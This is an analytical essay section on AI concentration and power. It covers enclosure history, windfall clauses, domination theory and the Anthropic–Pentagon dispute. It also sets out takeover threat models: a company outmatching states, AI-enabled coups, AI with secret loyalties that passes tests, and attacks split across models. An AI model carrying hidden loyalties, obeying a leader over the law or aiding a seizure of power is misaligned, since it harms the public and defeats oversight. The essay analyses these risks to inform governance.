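Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, used the agricultural writer Arthur Young's records of 231 farms from the late 1760s. After adjusting for climate and common rights, he could not detect a difference in efficiency between open and enclosed farms. But after rent and taxes, farmers kept £1.22 an acre on open farms and £0.24 on enclosed ones. Allen concluded that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners. His later book, *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, credits small open-field farmers with a considerable part of England's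 growth in agricultural productivity.

Heldring and colleagues' estimate is better evidence of what Parliamentary enclosure caused, because Allen could not correct for the fact that villages chose whether to enclose. Heldring and colleagues also question how Young selected his farms, since he planned much of one tour with landlords he met at the York races. Allen knew about this and saw no reason it would bias the comparison. Allen's data cover an earlier period and only farms with fairly light soil, so both findings could be right for the farms they cover.

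Neither study isolates the effect of private ownership. Parliamentary enclosure also joined up scattered strips of land and brought better roads, and Heldring and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gain to the end of common ownership. A parish could perhaps have built better roads without giving up its commons.

Compensation was incomplete. Commissioners gave land to people who could prove their rights, but informal rights were hard to prove and some people got nothing. Enclosing cost at least £12 an acre on average, so a farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five years' income from the farm. A Cato Institute research summary reports that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in unenclosed ones. Enclosure may well have passed the Kaldor–Hicks test while leaving many of these people poorer.

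### Where the comparison with AI fails

Williams argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) that AI makes it possible to enclose the scientific literature, which had been a shared resource. Williams says companies turn the literature into private wealth, while large amounts of low-quality AI text damage the system that produces it. Williams accepts that this works differently from fencing land.

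Training AI takes less from people than enclosure did, in that scientists can still read every paper after a developer has trained on it, while commoners could no longer graze their cows on a fenced field. Unlike the field, the model also did not exist until the developer built it.

Yet the ease of copying also weakens the case for private control. A private owner can stop people from ruining a field by grazing too many cows on it, but copying a model's weights doesn't wear them out. Running the model does take chips, but people with their own chips could run their own copies. The main economic reason to exclude them is to pay for training, and that reason doesn't apply to enclosing a field that already exists.

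The comparison is most useful for describing harm to the people and institutions that supply the text. If scientists can't find good papers among the fake ones, or writers stop publishing because nobody pays them, the commons shrinks. Protecting it doesn't require leaving it open to everyone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Indigenous communities that claim collective authority over data about themselves. A dataset that is open to everyone can still violate that authority.

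### Sharing the gains without sharing control

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed leaving land in private hands but charging its owners. He thought farmers owned the value they added by cultivation, but the land itself belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the community a ground rent. A tax on inherited property would fund a lump sum for each person at 21 and a pension from 50. In *Liberty, Equality, and the Boundaries of Ownership*, Lamb reads this as a defence of private ownership that includes a duty to redistribute. Under Paine's plan, people could demand these payments as a right, unlike the compensation in the Kaldor–Hicks test.

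Under this argument, an AI developer would keep what its own engineering adds and pay rent for the knowledge it drew on. A government might tax the amount of text used in training and divide the proceeds equally. But land has a rent because only one farmer can use a field at a time, whereas every developer can use the same text at once, so there is no obvious market rent on which to base the tax. A tax on volume would also charge as much for a page of spam as for a page of a medical journal.

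Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. If the share were 20% and the threshold $1 trillion a year, a developer that made a profit of $1.5 trillion would pay $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, so developers are easier to persuade, but it pays nothing while they are losing money. A developer could also keep its profits below the threshold for years by spending its revenue on more chips.

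Governments could instead take shares in AI companies, or tax their profits, and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with income from a fund built on its oil revenue. Alaska could set terms before companies extracted the oil because it already owned much of it, but governments don't own AI companies' models in the same way. A government would also have to decide whether to pay only its own citizens, even though the models were trained on text from all over the world.

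Equal payments don't necessarily compensate the people who lost the most. A translator who loses a $40,000 job and receives a $500 dividend is still much worse off, while a shareholder gets the same $500 on top of a large gain.

Payments also don't determine who makes the choices. If A controls the land and gives B 3 of the 18 bushels, both end up with 15, just as under joint control. But A still decides what they grow and whether B works there. Cohen criticises Nozick's followers for ignoring the disadvantage of living under someone else's orders.

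In the early 1770s the magistrates of Newcastle tried to enclose the town's common land and keep the rent. According to interest.co.nz, the townspeople successfully resisted, and would divide the rent equally if they gave up their right to use the land. The dispute inspired Thomas Spence, a local schoolmaster and one of the first people to propose a basic income. The townspeople could bargain with their rights in the land, but people who receive money under a windfall clause have nothing similar to withhold, so they have to accept the share and threshold the developer chose.

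## What power does exclusive control create, and can the gains be had without it?

If a single developer can cut off any customer for any reason, a newspaper that relies on its model has a reason not to criticise the developer, even if the developer has never cut anyone off. The newspaper would still depend on the developer if the developer sold the model at running cost, served everyone equally well and shared its profits with the whole population. This dependence is therefore a separate objection to exclusive control from objections about price or who gets the money.

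### Freedom as non-domination

The objection draws on an idea of freedom from the Roman republic, which holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he may do much as he likes, because he needs the master's permission. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defends a modern version. One party interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. It dominates the other if it can interfere at will, whether or not it does. In Pettit's example, an employer lets a worker speak freely at election time but could fire her for her political opinions, so she still speaks only with the employer's permission.

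On this view, it doesn't matter whether a developer uses its power wisely. Under Pettit's definition, Fable 5's hidden limits on building rival models would count as misrepresenting an option. Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible but kept the power to set them. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make".

Taken strictly, the definition covers too much, since a large enough crowd could overpower anybody. Pettit therefore asks only for adequate protection of basic liberties, such as communicating, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Losing the model that runs a firm's accounts and answers its customers might threaten these liberties, while losing a chatbot that plans holidays wouldn't.

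A rough measure of a developer's power over a customer is the largest loss it could impose before she left:

v₁ − v₂ + s

Here v₁ is what the model is worth to her beyond its price, v₂ is what her best alternative is worth, and s is the cost of switching. Based on Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, a sole developer could impose a monthly loss of up to $124.50 on the average American user. If a rival's model were worth $120 and switching cost $5, the limit would fall to $9.50. Competition protects her only if rivals decide independently whom to serve, because a shared blacklist would bring v₂ back to zero.

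The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, only individuals can be someone's superiors, and they can end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse their power. On this view, a customer would have a complaint against a developer's executives but not against the company, and the executives could answer it by sincerely renouncing their power. Pettit thinks a promise would change nothing if the company could break it at will.

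### How a company could outmatch a state

A developer's power over its customers would be much more serious if the customers included armies and police forces. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could happen in five steps:

1. AI makes some attacks too fast or too numerous for people to stop, such as hacking, fraud and drone strikes, so governments need AI to defend against AI.
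2. AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, and each month of progress brings a bigger improvement than the last.
3. A company with a lead of a few months at that point soon has a far more capable AI than any competitor.
4. Neither human institutions nor rival AI systems can defend against the leader's AI, so only that AI can provide protection from itself.
5. The company either sells its AI to the government, which then depends on it for law enforcement and defence, or keeps the AI for itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

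Cotra says that if a company sells AI it has trained to obey its chief executive, the result would be like a government run by foreign double agents.

The third step depends on how fast AI improves. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year and a rival follows the same path L years behind, the leader has g^L times as much effective compute as the rival.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 6-month lead |
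|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 10,000-fold | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 32 times | 1,000 times |

The top row shows the usual estimate for recent years. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic applied to all of effective compute, it would correspond roughly to the second row. In that row, a three-month lead is worth about as much as merging the five largest American fleets. This advantage is useful but nowhere near enough to overpower a state. Cotra's argument depends on much faster growth, and nobody knows how large an advantage would be enough.

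The argument also depends on the company controlling its own AI. If the AI pursued its own goals, the danger would come from the AI rather than from the company's leaders. The argument also fails if rivals steal or copy the company's methods during the crucial months.

### How a small group could seize power

A small group that could take over the state from inside might not need to outmatch it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove an old obstacle to this, the need for many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82%.

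Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or a company's chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person above everyone else.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who trains an AI hides an allegiance in it, and it passes the usual tests before an army or ministry starts using it. It might also build the same allegiance into the AI systems it helps to design.
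- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy, and use it before others can respond.

Only exclusive access depends directly on how few developers there are. A president could fill an army with obedient AI even if ten companies sold it. Secret loyalties could exist in any developer's models, including open-weight ones, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal what a model will do in every situation. But having several developers would help against both threats if the army bought from more than one, since a plotter would then have to corrupt several systems.

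Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems. Cotra similarly would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. She would also require them to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. Outsiders would have to verify that companies meet both requirements.

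Cotra's rule of selling to anyone conflicts with restricting models that are good at hacking. Under it, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview internally in April while offering it to only a few dozen partners. Giving several independent groups access would fit better with such restrictions, but it protects the public less directly.

### Reasons for doubt

The leading developers are still close together. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. If their AI speeds up research at about the same time, none may get far enough ahead to threaten a state. She doesn't think governments should rely on developers staying close, because it is hard to keep companies evenly matched and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

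Developers also depend on other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips, so their suppliers could cut them off. Google is less dependent because it has its own chips, but it still buys some chips, as well as electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each kind of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Power plants and data centres are hard to hide, and a company that designed a new weapon would still need factories to build it.

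The state has courts, police and an army. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's order shows that a company will obey while the government can force it to. It is weaker evidence that a company would obey if the government depended on its AI for defence. Officials would have to act before they became that dependent, but they might not know how capable a secret model was.

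A reader replying to Cotra thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully take over AI companies. The state would then control the AI, and the danger would be a president with an obedient AI workforce.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A private developer's control can also limit what a government does with AI. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

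The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and keep it out of government work, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

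Anthropic sued under two different laws and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such sweeping penalties.

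On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term rather than Anthropic's opinions. The majority left the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

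The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits that the department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, but one can share Henderson's concern without agreeing with Anthropic about warfare or surveillance.

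On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

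Anthropic could object only because the Pentagon needed its permission. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have ignored the developer's wishes. This is a real argument for some exclusive control, though Anthropic's check on the Pentagon was weak. The limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude existed only in the contract, and the California court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Hegseth also said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

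Critics say a company shouldn't have this power. The conservative America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, objects to "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. But Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a company has little veto power over a customer that can switch. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, its refusal would have been much closer to a veto, and the government would have had a stronger reason to seize its models. The case therefore supports having several developers that can each refuse, rather than one.

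### Six alternatives

Earlier sections found four possible gains from concentration or exclusive control: larger training runs, less duplicated research, recovery of training costs and restrictions on misuse. For each alternative, the table shows which of these gains would be kept and who could hold the developer to account.

| Arrangement | Large runs | Less duplication | Cost recovery | Restricted misuse | Answerable to |
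|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals under common rules | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Regulators, courts, customers who can leave |
| Regulated utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under published criteria | A regulator and courts |
| Allied public project | Yes | Yes | Mostly through taxes | Yes | Member governments |
| Research commons | No | Yes, if it publishes | Through grants and gifts | Only if it withholds dangerous work | Funders and other scientists |
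| Open weights | Partly | Partly | Weakly | No | Nobody in particular after release |
| Specialised models combined | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Customers who can swap models |

**Several rivals under common rules** would be the smallest change. Belfield suggests applying the rules to training runs above a certain amount of compute, which in 2024 would have covered only 5 to 10 companies. Developers would notify the government before a large run, assess its risks, protect the weights and pass independent tests before release. Those that refused could not buy large numbers of advanced chips. Output would suffer mainly because each developer could still use only its own chips, so they would miss the gain of roughly nine months from a merger.

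The rules could also miss capable models that use little compute. Belfield discusses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was close to that threshold and Grok 4 was well above it, although GPT-5 was more capable. Belfield would raise the threshold over time and accepts that the approach would become less useful if algorithms improved enough.

**A regulated utility** would be a single developer with a duty to serve customers at prices approved by a regulator. It could pool chips and research, and the regulator could set a price that covered its costs. In the earlier example, such a price produced more total surplus than an unregulated monopoly. Under a duty to serve, the developer also could not refuse customers at will. Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever they use internally is part of such a duty, but it would need a price limit, because a company could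 otherwise comply by offering its best model at a price no one would pay.

The regulator's main problem would be deciding what the next model should cost and how good it should be, with no rival for comparison. A utility that always recovered its costs would have little reason to avoid waste. It would also have to publish its reasons for refusing dangerous customers, and those customers would need a right of appeal.

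**An allied public project** is Belfield's most ambitious proposal. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. They would start with a pilot, increase investment gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

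The merger's main weakness is that it would concentrate power in governments, which is also why Forethought tentatively opposed a single Western project. No independent company would be left to refuse a request like the Pentagon's. Allies could provide a check if military uses required their consent, but they might have little real power in a project led by the United States. They would need enforceable rights to the models, or their own copies, to be safe from another order like the Commerce Department's, which did not exempt them.

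Konwinski's alternative is **a publicly funded research commons**. Universities, companies, governments and charities would provide scientists with chips, staff and access to advanced models, so they could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Konwinski compares this to the early internet, whose designers published protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison fits sharing methods better than training models, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while a frontier training run costs billions.

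Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook. With $1 billion a year for compute, the commons would be spending about a fortieth of Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that 40-fold gap would put the commons about 19 months behind. It might do better, since Chinese open-weight developers have stayed much closer to the leaders on far smaller revenues. Even well behind the frontier, its scientists could test the companies' models for faults and publish what they found, if the companies gave them access.

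**Open weights** do the most to remove a developer's power over users, because nobody can take back a model that users run on their own computers. The main weakness is that anyone can permanently remove the model's safeguards. Developers also find it harder to recover the training cost, unless they delay the release. Users without their own chips would still depend on the few companies that own most of the supply.

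**Combining many specialised models** could give people some of the benefits of a large model without a single owner. Suppose one model gets 90% of maths problems and 70% of programming problems right, and another has the reverse scores. A router, which is software that sends each problem to the better model, gets 90% right on both. Each developer can charge for its own model, and customers can replace one model without giving up the rest.

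The main weakness of dividing work among models is that nobody knows how to divide some of it. Ten models that can each complete a ten-hour job may not be able to complete a hundred-hour job together, because each may lack something the others have learned. Division can also help attackers, who could ask one developer's model to find a flaw and another's to exploit it, so neither developer sees the whole plan. And if most customers used the same router to assign their work to models, the company running it could cut off a developer by sending that developer's customers elsewhere.
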